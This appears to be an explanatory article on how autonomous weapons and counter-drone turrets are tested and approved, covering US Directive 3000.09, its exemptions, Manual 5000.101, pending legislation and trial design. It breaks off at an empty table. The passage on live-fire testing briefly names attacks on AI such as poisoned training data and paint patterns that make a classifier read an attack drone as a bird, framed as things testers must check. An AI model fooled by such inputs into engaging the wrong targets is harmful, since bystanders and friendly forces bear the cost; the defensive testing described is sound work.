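# Operational testing of autonomous weapons and counter-drone systems

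## What kinds of weapon are tried, and what kinds of trial are there?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A counter-drone system combines sensors and software with a means of defeating drones (a gun, an interceptor, a jammer or a laser), and may or may not be autonomous. In an operational test, ordinary troops use a system to try to carry out their mission under realistic conditions, including enemy action.

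The war in Ukraine has made armies want more autonomy and more defence against drones. Drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In October 2025 Russia's air campaign against Ukrainian cities used about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones, nearly 24 for every missile. Most drones and ground robots depend on a radio link to an operator, which an enemy can jam. Software that finds a target or steers a vehicle by itself could help armies deal with both large drone attacks and jamming, but they need to find out how often it fails before they rely on it.

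### The machines

A remotely operated weapon station is a gun on a motorised mount with a camera, a thermal sight and usually a laser rangefinder. The gunner sits under armour or some distance away and aims using a screen. Automatic fire control adds a computer that keeps the gun on the target the gunner has chosen and calculates how far ahead of it to shoot. This matters a great deal against drones. A small quadcopter is well under a metre wide, and if it crosses at 20 metres a second and a bullet takes 0.7 seconds to travel 500 metres, it moves 14 metres before the bullet arrives.

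An autonomous gun turret may use the same gun and mount as a turret operated by a gunner, but it also has a sensor that searches for targets and software that picks them out, so it can carry out a whole engagement by itself.

Interceptor drones are small aircraft that ram other drones or explode beside them. Typically, a pilot or a ground radar guides the interceptor close to its target, and an onboard seeker guides it the rest of the way. Some attack drones are controlled in a similar way. One example is the early Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition (a drone that circles before diving on its target). Its operators mostly flew it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026).

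Uncrewed ground vehicles are the most varied class. Many carry supplies, evacuate the wounded or clear mines, and some carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher. Driving and shooting can be automated separately. A vehicle may follow a route by itself while a soldier controls its gun remotely, or a soldier may drive while the turret tracks drones automatically. Public accounts often don't distinguish between the two functions. Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said in December 2025 that a ground vehicle with a .50-calibre machine gun had held off Russian attacks for 45 days. The brigade said the vehicle was under remote control or using AI, so it is unclear whether a soldier chose each target.

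### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a turret guards a supply depot and a quadcopter approaches.

1. Detect. A radar, microphone array, radio receiver or camera picks up something in the air. Software normally does this, though a sentry may notice the drone first.
2. Track. Software joins successive detections into a path and predicts where the object will be next.
3. Classify. The object may be an enemy drone, a friendly one or a bird. Software can attach a label and a confidence score, and an operator may check the video.
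4. Decide. Either an operator picks this object as a target, or software does so under rules that someone set beforehand.
5. Fire. Software can aim and choose the moment of the shot, even where a gunner has to hold down the trigger.
6. Assess. A camera or radar shows whether the drone fell. An operator or the software then fires again, or turns to the next target.

Software can now do all six, though its reliability is very uneven. How well it classifies depends heavily on the surroundings. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, contrasts the sky, where there is little clutter, with a war-damaged street, where a figure at a window might be hanging out laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues from this that humans should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat. The contrast is fair for high altitude but weaker just above a front line,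 where friendly drones also fly. Ukraine flies around 400 types of drone and uses hundreds of thousands a month, CSIS reports, and its battlefield software, Delta, includes a function for telling friend from foe.

"The operator" in step 4 may also be several people. By the same account, a typical strike with one small first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who makes the engagement call. Before step 1, a commander also decides where to put the turret, when to activate it and what it may shoot at. US policy gives that decision a good deal of weight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgement over the use of force can mean human involvement in how, when, where and why troops use the weapon, and doesn't have to mean manual control of it.

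### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and operator-supervised

There is no internationally agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which sorts weapons by whether a person or the weapon selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target. Homing missiles that lock on after launch also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make the seeker likely to find only the selected target.

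An autonomous weapon can select targets itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator step in and end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Many writers use different terms for the same scheme. According to the Congressional Research Service, a human is "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of a supervised one and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one.

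Whether the operator or the software selects the targets depends largely on the phrase "specific target group". Under the Department of Defense directive, a particular flight of enemy aircraft is such a group, but a general class or type of target, such as one model of aircraft, is not. So an operator who marks five drones on a screen has selected the targets, while one who sets a turret to shoot any quadcopter in its sector has left the selection to the software. Some cases fall in between. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that scatters before the swarm arrives, and the question is whether the swarm may then hunt the tanks one by one. Much the same question would arise if an operator approved a turret to fire on five incoming drones and a sixth joined them.

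The same turret can be semi-autonomous, operator-supervised or autonomous without supervision, depending on how it is used, though the gun, camera and most of the code may be identical. In semi-autonomous use, it draws a box around each drone, waits for the gunner to choose one, and then aims and fires. In operator-supervised use, it fires at any drone inside its sector while an operator watches with a stop button. If the army keeps that firing rule but removes the operator's means of stopping an engagement, the turret is autonomous without supervision. A stop button provides very little supervision if the engagement is over before a person can react.

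In real weapons, too, the software can do more than its users allow. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drone can reportedly carry out the whole mission cycle by itself. Yet in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The Altius is in effect a potentially autonomous weapon used semi-autonomously. The directive applies its approval rules for autonomous weapons to any weapon that has both modes.

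Outsiders often cannot tell which mode a weapon was in. A 2021 United Nations report on Libya led some analysts to conclude that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked autonomously, which its manufacturer disputes. Russia's V2U is a similar case. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, and it can reportedly select and engage targets with no operator at all, but CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on board a drone and that the V2U only comes closest. (Further on, the same paper has Russia "already fielding fully autonomous systems", so even its own usage wavers.)

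New definitions may also replace those in the 2023 text, since on June 5, 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. CSIS wants the definition to cover command software as well as munitions. This matters in practice for counter-drone work because one program may assign targets to several guns, in which case the selection happens outside the turret.

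### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Armies try out these weapons in several ways, and the word "test" covers most of them. The table gives the usual arrangement.

| Kind of trial | Who runs it | Who chooses the conditions | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | The developer's engineers | The same engineers | Whether a component or algorithm works on recorded or simulated inputs |
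| Developmental test | The contractor, then a government test team | The testers, working from the design requirements | Whether the system works as designed, and where it stops working |
| Soldier experiment | A military unit with a research or requirements office | The unit and the office, often with the maker's help | How soldiers use the system and what they would change |
| Demonstration | The maker or a sponsor in the armed forces | Whoever is presenting the system | That it can work at least once |
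| Operational test | A test agency independent of the developer | The agency, working from real missions and known threats | Whether ordinary troops can do their mission with it |
| Evaluation in combat | The fighting unit, often with the maker | Largely the enemy, the weather and the mission | What happened in those engagements |

Few weapons go through these stages one at a time. Simulation continues throughout, and a government team may collect data during the contractor's own tests.

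Autonomy makes the early stages of testing harder. Engineers testing an ordinary vehicle can assume that a trained driver will cope with surprises. Without continuous human control, the software has to observe, interpret and respond by itself in every condition the vehicle may meet. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats this as a key difficulty for testers. The guidebook warns that requirements for the software's behaviour are often vague or untestable, and nobody knows how opaque AI components will perform in untested situations. Responsibility for safety also shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester.

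Much of the public news comes from soldier experiments and demonstrations. An experiment can teach a lot about handling and tactics, but the unit may change the software, crew and task from one day to the next. Those changes make sense for learning, but they make it hard to estimate a failure rate. A demonstration is even weaker evidence. A film of a turret hitting three drones shows that it can hit drones, but the audience may never learn how many attempts came before.

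A trial's name is a poor guide to how rigorous it is. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), an "operational demonstration" is a formal event for fast-track programmes, with a written plan and report from the test agency. If the weapon is to go straight into service, the agency must run the event as though it were a full initial operational test. A "limited user test" may use a pre-production model and support only a preliminary judgement.

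The full initial operational test is the most demanding of these. It requires equipment representative of what troops will receive, trained operators, realistic combat conditions, and threats and targets like those the unit expects to meet. It must also cover the connected systems that the weapon needs to work, which for a turret could include a separate radar and the command network. Each US military department has a test agency that reports to the head of the service. The manufacturer's employees may take part only in the roles they would have on real missions, so an engineer who would not be at the front cannot restart the turret during the test. A separate manual from the Department of Defense (2024) sets procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

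Combat tests weapons against an enemy who is really trying to win, which no range can fully reproduce, but it is hard to count a weapon's successes and errors in battle. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years earlier, in which ten drones struck a field and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. If so, the attack shows that autonomous drones can kill soldiers in battle, but we can't calculate an error rate from it without knowing what else was in the field and how the software classified it.

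Whether such an event is a trial is also debatable. The Department of Defense directive separates testing, exercises and experiments from "fielding", which means making a weapon available for operational use or placing it into such use. Fielding can include prototypes, so a prototype that troops fire at a real enemy looks like a fielded weapon, even if its owners call the event a trial.

### Effectiveness and suitability

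Operational testers ask whether a system is effective and whether it is suitable. The Department of Defense instruction on operational testing defines effectiveness as the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions where an enemy interferes and other traffic crowds the airwaves. Because the measure applies to the unit, a high hit rate alone does not establish effectiveness. A turret that destroys nine drones in ten may still fail to protect a depot if the attackers send thirty, because on average three get through.

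Suitability is the degree to which troops can put the system into use and keep it in use. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, transport, spare parts, training, the number of people the system requires and whether they can understand its screen. A turret could shoot very well and still be unsuitable if its cameras needed realignment every morning by a specialist the battalion does not have. A system can also be easy to maintain but of little use, such as a cargo vehicle that any mechanic can repair but that cannot keep up with the infantry it supplies. Short demonstrations reveal little about suitability, since the maker's staff can charge the batteries, clean the lenses and reload the software between runs.

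## What must an autonomous weapon show before it may be fielded?

No treaty fixes how reliable an autonomous weapon must be before an army uses it, so each state sets its own conditions. The most detailed public conditions are American and come mainly from Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which also supplies the usual definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The department first issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023.

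The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. Experts quoted in Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) thought its new flow chart and working group would help weapons get through the review. To Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, the revision also seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into the arsenal. That reading seems fair, since the directive mostly describes how a weapon gets permission.

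The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. A driverless supply truck is therefore exempt unless it has a mounted weapon. An attack drone that a pilot flies by hand all the way to its target is probably exempt too.

### What testers have to establish

Section 3 of the directive requires developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, whichever purchasing route the programme takes, including fast-track routes.

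The tests should give commanders enough confidence that the weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. For example, if a turret is tracking a drone that leaves the turret's sector, the turret must hold fire or get further instructions. The weapon must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small.

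Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour and check whether the weapon's software can withstand repeated attacks. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it using new data. This requirement is sensible because some errors will only appear once the weapon is in service.

After the initial operational test, the service that owns the weapon keeps collecting data, and testers check that critical safety features still work after each software change. How much more they must test depends on the weapon's "operating states" and the permitted moves between them. A turret's states, for example, might be safe, searching, tracking, waiting for consent and firing.

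- An update makes the tracking smoother but leaves the states alone. Testers check that the stop button and the sector limits still work.
- An update adds a new state, such as tracking two drones at once. Testers examine how the turret behaves in that state.
- An update lets the turret go from tracking straight to firing, without waiting for consent. This changes the moves between states, and the whole weapon may need another operational test.

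The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how much of this extra testing to order. The director's office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

The directive sets no minimum hit rate or maximum error rate, so an outsider can't tell from it whether a turret that fires on one friendly drone in fifty would pass. It makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", and it ties the standard of testing to the harm an unintended engagement could do. On that principle, a gun whose bullets could reach a village needs stronger evidence than a launcher that throws nets.

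### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second.

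| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over force | Controls, training and tactics have demonstrably allowed them to do so |
| Limits on engagements | The design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, or stops them, or brings the operator back in | No separate check, though the general testing duty covers it |
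| People and objects that are not targets | The design and the planned use account for the risk to them | Tests reflect the possible consequences of an unintended engagement |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and reliability, and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors changes in surroundings, data and use |
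| Operators | No separate check | Training is available and in use, and the screen shows clearly what the weapon is doing |
| Law | Lawyers have finished a preliminary review | Lawyers have finished a full review |

For weapons with AI, the officials also check consistency with the department's ethical principles for AI both times.

The first review mostly covers designs and plans, and the second covers evidence. Neither comes very early. Formal development begins at the Milestone B decision point in a major programme and after the preliminary design review in other programmes. By then a company may already have built a prototype and fired it on a range. Tests and experiments don't count as fielding, so troops can also shoot at target drones for months without triggering the second review.

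It is hard to know how strict the reviewers are. Defense Department officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons for DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The department was still largely unforthcoming when the outlet returned to the subject in *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Without a public count of approvals and refusals, outsiders cannot tell whether the review stops bad weapons or only adds paperwork.

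### Which counter-drone guns skip the senior review?

The directive's flow chart puts four questions to the programme.

1. Is the weapon much the same as one that has already passed the senior review, or will troops use it only semi-autonomously?
2. Does it defend a crewed vehicle, ship or installation from sudden or massed attacks, firing only at materiel (equipment, as opposed to people) under an operator's supervision?
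3. Does it defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, again firing only at materiel under supervision?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel?

If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through ordinary purchasing procedures. If all four are no, it needs the senior review.

An attack drone counts as materiel because nobody is aboard, so many counter-drone guns pass. A turret whose gunner selects each drone is semi-autonomous and passes at the first question. A turret that guards a staffed supply depot and fires by itself under supervision passes at the second, even if it defends the depot from a distance over a network. A supervised turret that protects an uncrewed supply vehicle passes at the third.

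A small change to an exempt weapon can make the review necessary again. If the army removes the operator's means of stopping the depot turret, the weapon is no longer operator-supervised. If the turret may also shoot at soldiers advancing behind the drones, it no longer fires only at materiel. Interceptor drones that roam in search of enemy aircraft and choose their own targets would probably also need the review, because the exemption covers local defence.

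Other cases are unclear. An unstaffed radar mast is neither an installation with personnel nor a vehicle. A squad on foot is also neither, so if a robot carrying a turret walks beside the squad, the answer may depend on whether the turret officially defends the squad or the robot.

The case for these exemptions is fairly strong at sea, where a ship may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile and a stray round usually lands in water. The case is weaker for a depot beside a town, where friendly drones may be overhead and bullets that miss may land in the town. Under the directive, unacceptable collateral damage is a form of unintended engagement, so testers should examine misses as well as mistaken targets.

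An exempt gun still has to go through the Section 3 tests and a legal review. Under the directive, purchasing officials should record why the exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use the gun outside the exemption without specific approval. A unit without that approval would therefore break the rules if it tilted its depot turret down to fire autonomously on people along a road, even if the software allowed it.

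Most counter-drone guns like those armies are now trying out would probably qualify for an exemption from the senior review, so the Section 3 tests matter more for them. Pressure for speed is also growing. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aims to shorten the approval process for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

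### How much failure is acceptable?

The directive's definition of failure includes coding errors and broken parts, but also human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen situations on the battlefield. So if an enemy tricks a turret into shooting at a friendly drone, the turret has failed, even if every component worked as designed.

Minimising failure means reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still achieving the mission. It does not require reducing risk to the lowest possible level by never engaging.

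Suppose 100 hostile and 100 friendly drones fly past a turret over a month. On a cautious setting, it fires at 60 of the hostile drones and 1 of the friendly ones. On an eager setting, it fires at 95 hostile drones and 8 friendly ones. If it is switched off, it fires at no friendly drones, but all 100 hostile ones get through. The directive rules out switching it off as an ideal, but doesn't specify which of the two settings to use. The cautious setting may be right if the hostile drones only carry cameras. If they carry bombs and the friendly ones are cheap, a commander might well prefer the eager setting.

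### When does a weapon need a new review?

An approval covers a weapon used in a particular way. If the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs a new review before formal development and another before fielding.

For example, suppose an autonomous munition is designed to attack tanks in open desert. In desert trials, it mistook 1 in 200 of the civilian vehicles it encountered for tanks. The army now wants to use it in towns. The error rate may not hold there, because walls and trees partly hide vehicles. Even if it did hold, the munition would make more mistakes per flight because it would encounter far more civilian vehicles. The expected number of mistakes would rise from 0.05 on a desert flight with 10 civilian vehicles to 2 on a flight over a town with 400.

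Changing the type of target can increase mistaken attacks just as much. An army truck looks much more like a civilian truck than a tank does, so a munition that rarely attacked the wrong thing when used against tanks might often do so when used against trucks.

The directive doesn't define "substantially". A strict reading might require an army at war to send a weapon back for review every time the enemy changed its camouflage, while a loose one could allow a series of small updates to produce a weapon very different from the one that was reviewed. Services can consult the department's working group on whether a weapon needs review, but the directive doesn't require them to.

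### The waiver for urgent need

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review and its checks. The waiver provision doesn't mention the testing duties in Section 3, so on a plain reading the weapon must still be tested. With a waiver, though, the three senior officials don't have to verify the results before troops receive the weapon.

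The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced in AGORA, now requires the secretary to report each of these waivers to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The rule will also apply to any directive that replaces 3000.09. But the notice can arrive after the weapon is already in use, and the section gives Congress no veto.

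### What Manual 5000.101 adds

In December 2024 the test director issued Manual 5000.101, which sets Department of Defense procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It focuses on supervised learning, in which engineers train software on labelled examples, such as pictures marked "quadcopter" or "bird". It doesn't apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The department plans to extend it when test procedures for those methods mature.

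The manual covers the image classifier in a turret, but not a driving program trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator or a language model that assigns targets to several guns. Section 3 of the directive makes no exception for these kinds of AI, so testers must test them even though the manual gives no procedure for doing so.

The manual sets fairly demanding requirements for the software it does cover. Test agencies have to evaluate the AI model as part of the complete weapon, together with the weapon's operator. They must consider whether the model changed when engineers shrank it to fit the weapon's own computer. Test plans have to allow for randomness in training, which can produce different models from the same data. The agencies also need test data that the developer has never seen.

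Live-fire testing has to include attacks on the AI. An enemy might corrupt the software's training data, or find a paint pattern that makes the software classify an attack drone as a bird.

The manual also has testers check whether the operator can predict what the system will do, including in conditions beyond those it was built for, and whether the operator can notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. Testers also record how often the system does something it wasn't supposed to do. These measures are useful because a stop button achieves little if the operator doesn't realise that anything is wrong.

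Testing continues after fielding. The programme manager must specify in advance what will trigger new tests. Testers help detect changes in the incoming data, which might occur when a turret trained on summer images is first used in snow. They also support automatic alerts and ways to restore an earlier software version.

The manual has no general pass mark either. Each programme sets its own performance requirements, so a weapon with weak requirements can pass a very careful test.

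### The rewrite of the directive

The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, a deadline that fell on September 3.

The memorandum covers AI in national security generally. Agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also ensure, through testing and other means, that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability here means being able to monitor and correct a system, a much weaker requirement than human approval of each target. The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The updated directive is instead supposed to ensure the adoption of AI that respects the chain of command. The memorandum also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI.

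A week later Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth to object. He argued that a hasty update could weaken safeguards and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. This would give an enemy a reason to cause such an accident by manipulating a weapon the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. He asked six questions, including whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory, and wanted answers by June 26.

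The argument about deliberate manipulation is good and directly relevant to testing, because a weapon that makes few mistakes by chance may still make many when someone is trying to cause them. But Gallego's letter doesn't show that the update will weaken the tests, and he wrote it before there was a new text to examine.

The Pentagon appears not to have published a rewrite as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have finished one without releasing it, but until a new text appears, the 2023 version remains the best public guide to the rules.

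The 2023 text of Directive 3000.09 sets out how officials can approve weapons that select targets themselves. An official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", which is misleading if that phrase is taken in its usual sense.

### The Senate's proposal

On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set testing criteria. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but adds conditions on human control.

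Under the draft, weapons would have to allow supervision and let operators intervene or end an engagement. They would also need to have a fail-safe that permits manual control and to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Commanders and operators would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over force. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) attributes that wording to Senator Mark Kelly.

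Parts of the Senate text go further than the directive. Officials can now approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises if it passes the senior review. The Senate text would apparently rule that out, which could be a problem for a drone designed to keep working after the enemy jams its radio link. The record of near misses might be the most useful part for testers, since near misses are usually more common than accidents and can reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

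None of this is law yet. The House and Senate both released versions of the bill on December 8 and still have to settle their differences, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

### Article 36, Britain and Australia

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain, Australia, Ukraine, Russia and China are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not, though American policy requires legal reviews anyway.

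Lawyers need test results for such a review. For example, the law of war prohibits weapons that troops cannot direct at a specific military target. A lawyer judging whether an autonomous turret is one of them has to know how often it fires on the wrong things and in what surroundings. But the treaty doesn't set a method or an acceptable error rate, and states don't have to publish their findings. Relatively few states are known to hold reviews regularly.

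Britain's Ministry of Defence added its own rules for AI in November 2024, when it published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. JSP 936 covers military AI from office software to weapons, and applies from planning through testing to use. Defence organisations must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess the ethical risks and send the most serious cases higher up for approval. JSP 936 sorts projects mainly by risk, whereas the American flow chart sorts weapons by what they shoot at and what they defend. A supervised gun at a depot could skip the senior review in the United States, but in Britain the approval it needed would depend on how risky officials judged it to be.

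Australia puts more emphasis on control over the whole life of a weapon. In a 2019 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it described a "system of control" that includes design, testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the procedures for choosing targets. The gun's software then doesn't have to provide all the control. For example, a commander can make a mediocre classifier safer by allowing the gun to fire only in a sector where no friendly aircraft fly. But testers then learn little about whether the whole arrangement works by testing the gun alone.

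### Can anyone test for "appropriate" human judgement?

The American rules repeatedly require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. Testers can measure how long an operator takes to stop a turret, but they can't say whether 2 seconds is good enough unless someone has decided what "appropriate" means for that weapon. A service that wants its weapon approved also has an incentive to choose an easy standard.

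The US government has argued for years that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and on how troops use it. A ship's gun may have to fire at an incoming missile before a sailor could approve the shot, so the important human decision is when to switch it on. The same arrangement would be reckless for a munition that searches a town for people. A single fixed rule would either make the ship's gun useless or be far too lax for the munition. Britain has a similarly flexible standard, "context-appropriate human involvement".

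The reply is right about a single rule for all weapons, but it doesn't justify leaving each weapon's standard vague. For example, the army could decide before a trial that operators must stop at least 95 percent of mistaken engagements with friendly drones before the first shot. Testers could then stage such engagements without warning the operators and count how many they stop. The directive requires evidence before fielding that people can exercise judgement, and the manual has testers measure whether operators notice and correct unexpected behaviour. Neither document requires the army to set such a threshold or publish the one it chooses.

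## How is a trial designed, and how much can it prove?

Suppose an army is considering buying a gun turret that finds, tracks and fires at small drones while an operator watches and can press a button to stop it. The army has one turret, a firing range for six weeks and a few hundred target drones. Its rules may require a test, but someone still has to decide what to fly against the turret, how many times, and what counts as a success. Those decisions limit what the results can prove, even if the turret shoots well.

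### The question and the measures

Testers need a more specific question than whether a turret works, such as how many fewer drones reach a supply depot when the turret guards it than when the depot relies on its present defences. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing, published in September 2025, recommends breaking a mission down until the testers understand what the system must do, where, when and with whom. How an autonomous system does a task can matter as much as the result, because allies and bystanders are nearby. For example, a turret has not done its job if it stops every drone by firing across the depot's access road, where it could hit people.

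The main measure could be the share of attacking drones that the turret stops before they come within 100 metres of the depot. Testers would also record how many rounds it fires per drone, how long it takes to open fire and how often it breaks down. They also need to measure mistakes, for example by the share of passing friendly drones that it fires at, and how well the operator supervises it. The team should choose the main measure before the trial so that it can't pick the most flattering of a dozen results afterwards.

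### The baseline, and why the Army tested shotguns

A hit rate means little without a comparison. Stopping 16 of 20 drones at close range is impressive for the turret if soldiers with ordinary weapons stop 6 of 20 on the same flight paths, but much less so if they stop 15.

Terrill (2026) reports in *The Army turns to an old standby to take down drones* that US Army soldiers tested a shotgun, one of the simplest alternatives, to create a control group for counter-drone technology. A control group shows what happens without the new equipment. For a fair comparison, the shotgun team and the turret should face the same types of drone, on the same paths and in the same weather, with the runs in random order.

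The baseline also depends on which shotgun, cartridge and shooter the testers choose.

Person and Schwennesen (2026) point out in *Blast from the Past* that the standard military shotgun evolved for fighting at close quarters, while sporting shotguns evolved for hitting things that fly. Their article previews work at West Point's Shotgun Anti-Drone Defense Lab, which aims to use measurements as the basis for advice about shotguns and training. Allison (2026) reports in *Tungsten shotgun shells beat lead against drones in trials* that tungsten shot worked better than lead against small drones in British Army trials, though the army had not yet tested copper. A turret that beats a short-barrelled shotgun loaded with lead may therefore not beat a sporting gun loaded with tungsten.

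Shooters vary even more. *Learning Lessons from Ukraine* (Strout, 2026) describes a three-day event near Fort Bragg in May 2026, which may or may not have been part of the same effort. Soldiers, some of them from the Army Marksmanship Unit, fired various types of ammunition at drones flying faster than 40 miles an hour (about 18 metres a second). Such specialists would set a much harder baseline for the turret to beat than a supply clerk with an hour's training. The right shooters for the depot trial are the soldiers who would guard the depot. Strout gives no hit rates, so the event can't supply a baseline number.

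A shotgun has a short range, so it is a baseline only for the last stretch of a drone's flight. At 400 metres the turret needs a different baseline, such as a machine gun with a human gunner. The most informative baseline for autonomy may be the same turret with its automatic functions switched off. If the turret does as well without them, its success comes from the gun and the sight, and the army could do without the software.

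### How conditions multiply

The turret's performance will depend on its surroundings. Suppose the testers pick six factors:

- three types of drone: a quadcopter, a fast first-person-view drone and a small fixed-wing aircraft
- three ranges: near, middle and far
- day or night
- dry weather or rain
- enemy jamming on or off
- low or high clutter, meaning birds, trees and other things that a sensor could confuse with a drone.

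These factors give 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations, so ten engagements at each would make 1,440. If each engagement takes 15 minutes to set up, run and record, the trial lasts 360 hours, or 45 eight-hour days. A more accurate turret also destroys more target drones, and the testers can't control when it rains.

The list still leaves out the number of drones attacking at once, their direction and the alertness of the operator. It also assumes that one model can represent every drone of its type. An official of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organisation, told Janes in July 2026 that more varied targets give better test results. That is surely right, but each new target adds another 48 combinations to this trial.

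How much a trial can prove also depends on who picks the conditions. Canada runs a "Sandbox" where companies try out counter-drone equipment against drones flown by a team playing the enemy. The Government of Canada's *Counter Unmanned Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2024 Test Plan Template* lets the company set its own test objectives and request the types and numbers of targets. This is a reasonable way to help firms develop a product, but it would be a poor way to decide whether to buy one, because a company naturally asks for targets its product can hit. The Government of Canada's *Counter Uncrewed Aerial Systems (CUAS) 2027 (Urban) Test Plan Template* adds evaluation criteria to the daily schedule, so the standard is at least written down before testing starts.

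### Getting by with fewer engagements

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, American rules require statistical test methods. The best known is the designed experiment, which varies several factors at once in a planned pattern so that each engagement gives information about all of them.

For example, the testers could fire once in each of the 144 combinations. Jamming would be on in 72 engagements and off in 72, with the other five factors balanced between the two groups. Comparing the groups would show the average effect of jamming, and the same 144 engagements would show the average effects of darkness, rain and the other factors. With a hit rate around 80 percent, each comparison between two groups of 72 would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. But the testers would learn almost nothing about any particular combination, such as a quadcopter in the rain at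 long range.

They could go further and run half the combinations, for example only those in which an even number of the four yes-or-no conditions (night, rain, jamming and high clutter) is difficult. That leaves 72 combinations, and each condition is still difficult in half of them. But if the turret has extra trouble when it is both dark and jammed, the testers can't tell this from extra trouble when it is both rainy and cluttered. They also never test the turret on a clear night without jamming or high clutter, because that has exactly one difficult condition. The design relies on such joint effects being small, or on the testers knowing enough engineering to guess which one is responsible.

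A third approach looks for faults instead of estimating rates. Many software faults appear when two particular settings coincide, so the testers make sure that every pair of settings occurs at least once. For this turret, nine engagements are enough:

| Drone | Range | Light | Weather | Jamming | Clutter |
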